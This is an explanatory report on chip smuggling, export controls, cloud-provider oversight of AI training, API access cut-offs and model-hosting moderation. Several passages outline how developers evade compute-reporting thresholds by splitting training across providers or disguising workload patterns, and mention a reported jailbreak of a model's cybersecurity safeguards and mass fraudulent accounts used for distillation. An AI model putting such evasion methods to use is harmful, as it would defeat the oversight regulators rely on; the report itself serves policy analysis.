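Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. The first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false or exaggerated claims and for undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each probably sells.

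The first method gives about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the detection rate is based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI concedes that a rate of 10% would imply a very different total from a rate of 80%. Trade statistics provide another check that doesn't require guessing the detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

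The known cases show how little the chip maker sees after a sale. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which build them into machines and sell the machines. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes a December 2025 visit to a Southeast Asian warehouse by one of the eight American export-control officers who covered the whole world that year. According to an indictment, the officer saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones.

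Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026. If Nvidia's account is right, it stopped selling about 17 months before the government required it to.

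Nvidia had lobbied against tighter controls for years, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of smuggling. He changed his position on 3 December 2026. According to the German investor article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), he told a Senate committee that he believed people did smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips, and that no single company could stop it. A chip maker in this position fits Kraakman's second condition for compelling a gatekeeper well, because it has too little reason of its own to act.

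Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without smuggling them into China by paying a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore to run their work. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. Cloud companies in Singapore could then buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI compute and that smuggling supplies about 22% of this year's.

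The controls have still hindered Chinese developers somewhat. According to Epoch AI, smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, counting smuggled and rented chips. Mint reports estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by roughly six months. Nobody knows how much of that lead the controls produced, because the two industries also differ in other ways. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. If he is right, the controls have limited how much computing these developers can do but have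 not kept them from using the best hardware.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In 2026 the US loosened its policy on one class of chip and tightened its policy on rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that in January the bureau began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Until then it had presumed it would deny them. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that the H200 is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip and that the US government takes 25% of the sales. Licences approved between December 2025 and May 2026 covered nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

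The H200 licences also make the buyers gatekeepers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer has to vet its own customers and prevent barred organisations from using the chips remotely. American officials can hardly check this inside China. Chinese officials also reportedly told some companies that they could buy H200s only in special circumstances, such as university research, because Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips.

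On 16 November 2026 the BIS released a rule on remote access to AI chips. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

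If a data centre won't or can't say enough about its customers, the rule presumes that the chip seller knew a licence was necessary. This gives the seller a strong reason to refuse any data centre that doesn't disclose enough. Operators that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Exporters also need licences for nearly all advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

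Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where chips are (Teleamazonas, *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips*, 2026). Nvidia had previously made the software optional and opposed a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

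Some Southeast Asian operators have contracts with Chinese customers that let them cut off service if American export rules change, so they can now refuse without breaching them. They may find replacement customers, since American AI companies are short of data centres, though people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that prices may have to fall. Others expect some smaller operators with only Chinese customers to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. That would be displacement, in which a refused activity moves to another supplier, here one that nobody monitors.

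The rule is too new to judge. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress thinks it could roughly halve Chinese remote access, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. The BIS has not yet said how it will decide licence applications, or what happens to an operator that has applied but received no answer when the 90 days run out.

### Four jobs for a cloud provider

The November rule uses data centres mainly to refuse one group of customers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues made a broader proposal, that the law give four roles to compute providers, meaning any company that makes large-scale computing available for AI.

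A provider would act as a securer by protecting customers' models and data from theft. Large providers already do much of this, and Heim and colleagues judge the usual protection adequate against opportunists but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, a provider would record who used how much compute, so that investigators could later trace a harmful system to its developer. As a verifier, it would check what customers say about themselves and their work. For example, if a developer declared that it was training several small models, which the law doesn't require it to report, the provider would compare the declaration with the developer's pattern of use and report any mismatch to the regulator.

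The provider's fourth role is enforcer. In the simplest version, the provider withholds chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run. The provider could also slow a job while officials review it, reduce the number of chips, or close the account. Heim and colleagues treat enforcement separately from verification because the police may have grounds for a cut-off that don't appear in the provider's data, and because a violation the provider finds may call for a fine instead. Providers can also enforce their own terms of service, even if no law requires it.

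What they can enforce depends on what they can see. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and studied privacy policies to find out. The main categories are these:

| What the provider can look at | What it reveals | How a customer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, login locations | Who is probably renting | False details or a shell company |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer can have done | Very hard to alter, but the customer can split work among providers |
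| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training or like serving users | Disguise the pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | A closer estimate of the computing actually done | The same kind of disguise |
| Code, training data, settings | What the model learns and which tests the developer ran | Providers don't normally collect these |

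A frontier training run has a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchanging data with one another in regular ways and little with the outside world. Chips that answer users' questions have a less even load and more outside traffic. Researchers trained software on records of more than 3,000 jobs, and it could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy.

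Heim and colleagues warn that those jobs were more uniform than real customers' work, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. For example, if 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are frontier training runs and the software misjudges 5% of each kind, it will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be wrong. A provider would therefore have to follow up each flag by asking the customer, as banks do with suspicious payments.

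To learn what a model is trained on, a provider would have to read the customer's files. Providers promise not to do this except when the law or their systems require it, and few companies would rent from a provider that read their files. Confidential computing might avoid this problem. Many modern chips have a sealed area where code runs hidden from the provider, and the chip can produce a certificate of what it ran. A developer could then prove that it ran a safety test without revealing its model. Heim and colleagues describe this as unproven in commercial use.

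### Counting a training run

Computing time is the one thing a provider can measure well, so rules have used it as a trigger. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations (single multiplications or additions) for training a model.

Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the H100's rated peak in a number format common in AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 35% utilisation. The cluster performs

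10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second.

At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 330 days. The job would take about 33 days with 100,000 chips, and finishing in 90 days would require about 37,000. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a lower working speed for each chip. The estimate is sensitive to such assumptions, so a regulator would have to specify them.

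The same order also required owners to report clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, equal to 100,000 of these chips at full speed. The 10,000-chip cluster has a tenth of that capacity, so its owner would not have had to report the cluster, even though it could complete a reportable training run in eleven months.

Suppose the developer divides the work equally among ten providers to avoid notice. It can use them one after another, moving the partly trained model from each provider to the next, or use all ten at once.

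| Arrangement | What each provider supplies | Operations each provider counts | Rate each provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 100,000 chips for 33 days | 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^19 a second |
| Ten providers in turn | 100,000 chips for 3.3 days | 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^19 a second |
| Ten providers at once | 10,000 chips for 33 days | 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^18 a second |

A developer can split its computing equally among ten providers, using them in turn or all at once. Either way, each provider counts only a tenth of the threshold and has nothing to report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total. This would expose a developer that uses the providers in turn, because each would see a customer working fast enough to pass 10^26 operations within 33 days, even though it left after three. It wouldn't expose a developer that uses all ten at once,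 because each would see a customer who would need 330 days to reach the threshold.

Using ten sites at once is technically harder. Training a large system currently requires chips in the same place, because they exchange data constantly and connections between distant data centres are slower. The extra traffic between sites is also a sign of split training, since an ordinary large training run sends little data outside its data centre. A developer that solved the engineering problem would still leave a record at each site, and a regulator that could add up the ten records would find the full 10^26 operations. Providers would have to report customers well below the threshold for this to work. Reporting everyone above 10^24 operations would include anyone who used 10,000 chips for three and a half days, and many of those customers would be of no interest to a regulator.

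Adding up compute also works only if providers can trace all ten accounts to the same developer. Ten shell companies would look like ten medium-sized customers. Counting compute is therefore of limited use unless providers know who their customers are.

### Rules on knowing the customer

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and the US government has twice ordered similar rules for cloud companies. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order extended this to foreign resellers and added reports on foreigners who train large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS* (2024). IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the legal term for this kind of rented computing.

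A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required every American cloud provider to run a customer identification programme for foreign customers and report on it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, the department could then have blocked or set conditions on certain customers' use of cloud services if it believed they might use them for malicious cyber activity.

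A US government telecommunications advisory committee had criticised the broad identity check as ineffective against cyber threats, intrusive and bad for American providers' competitiveness. Heim and colleagues argued that neither the order nor the proposal gave anyone explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might later do harm, and that neither required identity checks on domestic customers. They recommended checking only customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, whether foreign or domestic, and checking them more carefully.

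The proposal stalled, and no final version appears to have been issued. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on AI training, though Trump's own 2021 order on foreign customers was separate. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy made in March 2025.

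Customer checks have returned through export controls instead. The H200 licences and the November rule both require checks on who is using the chips, but these cover nationality and ownership, not large training runs. Because the November rule applies to exports, it seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States, including those an American data centre rents to a Chinese company. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which could close that gap. No American rule in force appears to require a cloud provider to tell the government that a customer, foreign or domestic, has trained a model above a given size.

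### What cloud providers have refused so far

Without such a rule, providers have refused customers for other reasons. The best-documented refusal over a customer's conduct is Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

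Microsoft reached that decision without opening the customer's files. Smith said reviewers used the company's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. This matches Heim and colleagues' description of what a provider can see. The bills showed how much storage the customer used and where. Journalists with sources inside the Israeli military reported what the storage was for, after Microsoft had hosted the data for years.

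Employees had been pressing Microsoft for longer than the newspapers had. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former staff, wanted the company to end all its work for the Israeli military. Its protesters interrupted Microsoft's 50th-anniversary event in April 2025 and occupied Smith's office in August, and Microsoft dismissed several of those involved. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and did not credit the protesters. Their campaign probably made the story harder for the company to ignore, but the timing suggests that the article was the immediate cause of Microsoft's decision. The group got much less than it wanted, since Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

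The refusal had a limited effect on Unit 8200. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, before Microsoft had cut off any services, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud. The unit lost some time and a supplier, but it still had other suppliers available.

Microsoft's refusal to serve Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, was quicker and broader, but it didn't last. The European Union put Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, under sanctions in July 2025. Within days Microsoft suspended its services, and Nayara's staff lost their email and access to company data. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that an American company had cut off an Indian one over European rules that neither country's law required it to apply. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month. The case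 had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how fast a provider can act when it only has to match a customer's name to a list. It also shows that a provider operating in many countries may enforce one government's sanctions in another country, and that a customer with access to a local court can challenge the decision there.

In 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway, a customer that hosts software for other developers. Suspending an account like that harms everyone whose software depends on it, including people who have no contract with the cloud provider and have broken no rule. Heim and colleagues rate closing accounts as highly feasible and already common, but providers can't currently refuse to run one particular model unless they look at customers' code or data. A provider that objects to one user of a platform may therefore have to choose between asking the platform to remove that user and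 cutting off the whole platform.

No chip maker or cloud provider is publicly known to have refused a frontier training run because it thought the model too dangerous or the developer too careless. A quiet refusal in a contract negotiation could have gone unnoticed. But the few customers who place such orders are worth billions of dollars to their suppliers, and developers with their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, seldom need to place them. A provider would also have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, from a request for chips that looks much like any other large order.

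A provider may also compete with its customers. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, whose AI business, xAI, develops the rival Grok models. SpaceX evidently values the rent more than whatever it might gain by holding a competitor back. If it later refused service and cited safety, customers and regulators would have trouble telling whether it objected to Anthropic's models or wanted to hurt a competitor, because the refusal would benefit SpaceX either way.

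## What happens when a model developer withdraws access?

Unlike a cloud provider, a model developer that sells API access handles every request its customers make, so it can cut off a customer between one request and the next.

### Keys, terms and contracts

When a firm opens an account, the developer issues it a key, a long secret string that the firm's software sends with every request. The developer's servers use the key to check that the account may use the requested model before running it. To end the service, the developer marks the account as closed in its own records. The firm's next request then gets an error message. If the firm runs an app for practising Spanish, for example, users would see the chatbot stop in the middle of a conversation.

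The same check lets a developer take milder measures, such as capping requests per minute, withholding one model, or keeping old models available while refusing access to new ones.

A developer can withdraw access to a model only if it keeps the weights to itself. OpenAI treats this control as a safeguard in its agreement with the US Department of War. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software around them, and does not put them on "edge devices" (hardware in the field), where someone might use them in autonomous weapons. A copy of the model stored on a drone would keep working even if OpenAI objected to the mission.

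Contracts restrict a developer's ability to withdraw access more than the technology does. Small customers accept standard terms, which usually let the developer suspend anyone who breaks its usage rules. These terms also usually forbid customers from using the model's answers to build a competing model. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, often with a notice period. Some of these contracts include a change-of-control clause, which lets one side cancel if the other gets a new owner. In August 2026 OpenAI used such a clause against Cursor.

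### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI, and its users choose among models from several developers. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The purchase closed on 14 August, so a competitor of OpenAI now owned one of its customers.

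Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites past breaches by Musk's companies as the reason. Twitter, now X, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The violation was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not accuse it of wrongdoing, but was refusing service because of what it expected the new owner to do.

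The clause gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day of access, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the models it already had but would get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, was more conciliatory and said that his company was talking to OpenAI. He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Truell had an interest in making the loss look small, and the share of customers affected could be larger than 5%. For example, if a fifth of customers sent a quarter of their requests to OpenAI and the others sent none, OpenAI would handle 5% of the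 traffic, but one customer in five would lose a model they relied on.

Cursor still had good substitutes. It already offered models from Anthropic and Google, and it had helped train SpaceX's Grok 4.5, which came out in July on every Cursor plan. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX's own chart put Grok 4.5 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks.

Anthropic offered help within hours. Its co-founder Tom Brown said it planned to add computing capacity for Claude models in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anthropic stood to gain the programmers OpenAI was giving up. It also had a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, because it rents computing power from the company for roughly $1.25 billion a month, according to Park of the news site Forkast.

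OpenAI told Cursor's users how to keep using its models. They could enter a personal OpenAI key in Cursor's settings, install OpenAI's Codex coding assistant inside the editor, or connect through an account with Amazon or Microsoft. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports that a personal key would work for chat and for agents running on the user's own computer, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents or automated tasks. Users would also pay OpenAI separately for each request.

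On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement also has stronger protections on how customers may use its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both teams made the agreement possible.

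### What the threat won

OpenAI withheld its newest models from Cursor for about three months, but never cut off the models Cursor already had. Withholding new models probably gave it more leverage than cutting off old ones would have. Cursor's users could easily replace an older OpenAI model with Claude or Grok, but a company that sells a choice of the best models looks worse each month that one of them is missing. Grok Build named Astra when it announced the deal.

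The value of the protections OpenAI got in return depends on details that neither company has published. Requests from a coding tool like Cursor normally pass through the tool maker's servers, so SpaceX could in principle collect OpenAI's answers and train Grok on them. A strong agreement would keep those answers from the people who build Grok and let OpenAI verify this, while a weak one would only repeat a ban on distillation that xAI has already broken once. It is also unclear how much the threat added, because a supplier would probably ask for new terms anyway when a customer changes hands.

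The concessions may not all have come from SpaceX. Clubic, a French technology site, relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted revenue before listing its shares, that SpaceX didn't want to weaken a product it had just paid $60 billion for, and that it may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed any of this, and the companies have not disclosed the price.

OpenAI's advice that Cursor's users switch to personal keys also fits awkwardly with its stated reason, that it couldn't trust SpaceX with its technology. A programmer who uses a personal key inside SpaceX's editor exposes much the same answers. Personal keys do let OpenAI monitor and close each user's account separately, and they keep SpaceX from buying in bulk, but they also move paying customers from Cursor to OpenAI. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research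 firm IDC, argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex.

European law would have given Cursor little help. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

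### Cutting off competitors

Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025. After reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that computing capacity was short and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude and invited users to use their own API keys. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, a start-up called Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained its direct access to Claude.

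In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and it said OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

A reported cut by Google is harder to assess. SoftwareSeni, a software development company, writes on its website that in March 2026 Google told Meta it could no longer supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. Meta had been using Gemini to moderate content, detect scams, run advertising and help its programmers. Neither company has published the size of the reduction, and both declined to comment to Reuters. SoftwareSeni thinks Google was short of chips and also unwilling to favour a competitor. The shortage was real, but a company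 rationing its models will naturally start with the customer it least wants to help. Meta launched its own model, Muse Spark, within weeks. SoftwareSeni presents it as a response to the cut, but it must have been in development before Google gave notice.

Anthropic's broadest restriction is based on ownership. It had long barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other unsupported countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of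 millions of dollars.

A refusal can enforce a rule, weaken a competitor, or both. One way to tell is to look at what the customer would have to change to get service back. Windsurf got Claude back by changing its prospective owner, not its conduct, which suggests the aim was to weaken a competitor. OpenAI resumed full supply to Cursor while SpaceX still owned it, once the two had agreed on new conditions. That looks more like enforcing a rule, although a ban on distillation also protects OpenAI's market.

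Lost revenue is also evidence of a developer's motive for withdrawing access. Anthropic gave up substantial revenue to exclude Chinese-controlled companies, many of which don't build AI models. A purely competitive rule would have excluded only those that do. But the rule still hampers Alibaba and other Chinese rivals, so the lost revenue doesn't settle whether the motive was competitive.

Developers also close accounts for misuse, such as writing malware or running scams, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on such cases. Most of these accounts belong to individuals or small groups, and the developer loses little by closing them. Public disputes with large customers have mostly been about who may compete with the developer or who controls the relationship with end customers.

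### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, went mostly to vetted organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

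According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the safeguards were meant to limit certain cybersecurity work, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic said that its own tests had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. It obeyed, but objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

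Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, and said it did so to ensure it complied. An API key identifies an account, which usually belongs to a company. A bank in New York might use one key for staff of 20 nationalities, an assistant on its website, and software agents that run overnight. To keep serving only Americans, Anthropic would have had to learn the nationality of everyone whose requests reached the models through that key. An American billing address wasn't enough, because under American export law, letting a foreign national in New York use a controlled technology can count as a "deemed export".

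Assaf Hamdani warned that intermediaries may turn away innocent customers to avoid liability, and Anthropic's response is an extreme case of this. The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign, so every customer lost access to the model.

Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms could have built much on it. Greenberg Traurig points out that firms whose software automatically adopts the newest model were at greater risk. Their systems might have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone choosing to, and then failed on 12 June.

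Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export-control law now appears to provide the power to exclude users from AI models, at least when the developer is American and has not released the weights. Farrell and Newman found in 2019 that a similar power was missing on the internet. The order took effect the same day, far faster than controls on chips.

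The shut-off was temporary. By September Anthropic was selling Fable models again.

### How customers get round a cut-off

A refused customer can often reach the same model through another seller. Amazon's Bedrock service offers OpenAI's models as well as Claude, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI tells people who run Codex through Bedrock to take questions about credentials and permissions to Amazon, so Amazon handles much of the work of admitting customers. When OpenAI refused Cursor, Cursor's users could therefore still sign up with Amazon themselves, as OpenAI intended. A developer that wants to exclude someone completely needs every reseller to exclude them too. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any provider was still passing their requests to the suspended Claude models.

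Some customers lie about who they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so volume alone wouldn't reveal most of them. Anthropic said the developers had bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude from large pools of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. It said it found the campaigns partly by spotting the same patterns of questions across many accounts. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with all three. Azumo's *OpenAI Designs Silicon, SpaceX Sells $27B in Compute, Anthropic Writes Congress* lists a later Bloomberg report that Anthropic accused Alibaba too.

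Closing a false account stops further questions, but the customer keeps the answers it has collected. This makes it hard to prevent distillation, in which the customer trains its own model on those answers, by refusing service. The developer has to notice the customer before the customer has collected enough answers to be useful. A firm that only wants a working chatbot needs the service every day, so closing its account disrupts it even if the developer acts late.

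A refused customer can also switch to an open-weight model, though the best of these are weaker than the best closed models. According to Xiaomi, its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 in September 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. That was the highest score among the open-weight models in Xiaomi's comparison. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A difference in index points doesn't translate directly into time, but Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the estimate that Chinese developers trail American ones by roughly six months gives a fair idea of the lag.

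The lag between open-weight models and the most capable models matters mainly to customers who need the most capable one, such as a security firm trying to find flaws before attackers do, and only until open-weight models catch up. Running an open-weight model also takes engineers and chips that a small firm may not have.

### Large customers can refuse too

In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen Hamilton might restrict or stop their use of advanced models unless Anthropic and OpenAI guaranteed not to misuse their intellectual property. Part of the dispute was over the logs that developers use to detect misuse. In June Anthropic had reserved the right to keep records of Fable use for 30 days to detect complex and novel attacks. Before offering the models through its own products, Palantir, which sells data software to governments and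 large companies, wanted an irrevocable promise that Anthropic would keep no records.

If Anthropic agreed, it would give up much of its power to enforce rules on those users. It could still refuse a request as it arrived, but it couldn't look back at earlier ones to see, for example, that a series of harmless-looking questions added up to an attack. The customers' fear is reasonable, since a developer that stores their questions holds their trade secrets. Both developers say they don't train on business customers' data by default.

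These customers can act on the threat because they have alternatives. Nvidia already limits Claude to less sensitive tasks and uses its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, has barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Microsoft has been offering worried companies isolated cloud systems and its own models. A small firm with the same worry lacks that bargaining power and in practice can only accept the standard terms or use an open-weight model.

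## Can model-hosting sites enforce rules on files anyone can copy?

A small firm that dislikes a developer's terms can download an open-weight model, usually from a hosting site. The site can refuse to host a model or to let a particular person download it, but it cannot control copies that people already have.

Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied three of these sites in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. Hugging Face, founded in 2016, hosts many kinds of models and datasets, uploaded by students as well as companies such as Meta. Visitors can download a model, try it in the browser or pay Hugging Face to run it. GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, hosts all kinds of code, including software for running AI models. Civitai, which opened in late 2022, specialises in image models. It shows sample pictures beside each model and lets visitors make their own on the site.

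Most files on Civitai are small add-ons to a larger image model. The most common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights that steers the model towards a style, an object or one person's face without changing the model's own weights. The user loads both files together. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 231,252 models from Civitai in January 2025, and 221,304 of them were add-ons.

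### Why a model is hard to judge

A moderator can open a photograph and see whether it breaks a rule, but opening a model file shows only numbers. Gorwa and Veale argue that hosts have to treat model files as both content and tools.

A model is content because people can get some of its training data back out. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also produce something that no single document contained, such as a biography pieced together from many sources. The host usually can't see the training data, so it may not find out what a model can reproduce until people have started using it. In some cases the file itself may be illegal. British law on child abuse images covers data that someone could convert into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale think some image models would meet that definition.

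The same model file can serve a researcher and a harasser. A host can judge it by what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what they could do with it. Intent is the easiest to check, since uploaders write a title and description, but they can lie. To learn about actual misuse, the host has to monitor other websites. If it judged by possible misuse, it would have to remove almost every general-purpose image model.

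Hugging Face faced this problem in June 2022, before it had a detailed content policy. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, had trained GPT-J on posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board, used the model to post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive at first suggested keeping the model available with warnings but without the browser demo. The staff later blocked all access because they couldn't find a licence or an entry check that would limit the model to research.

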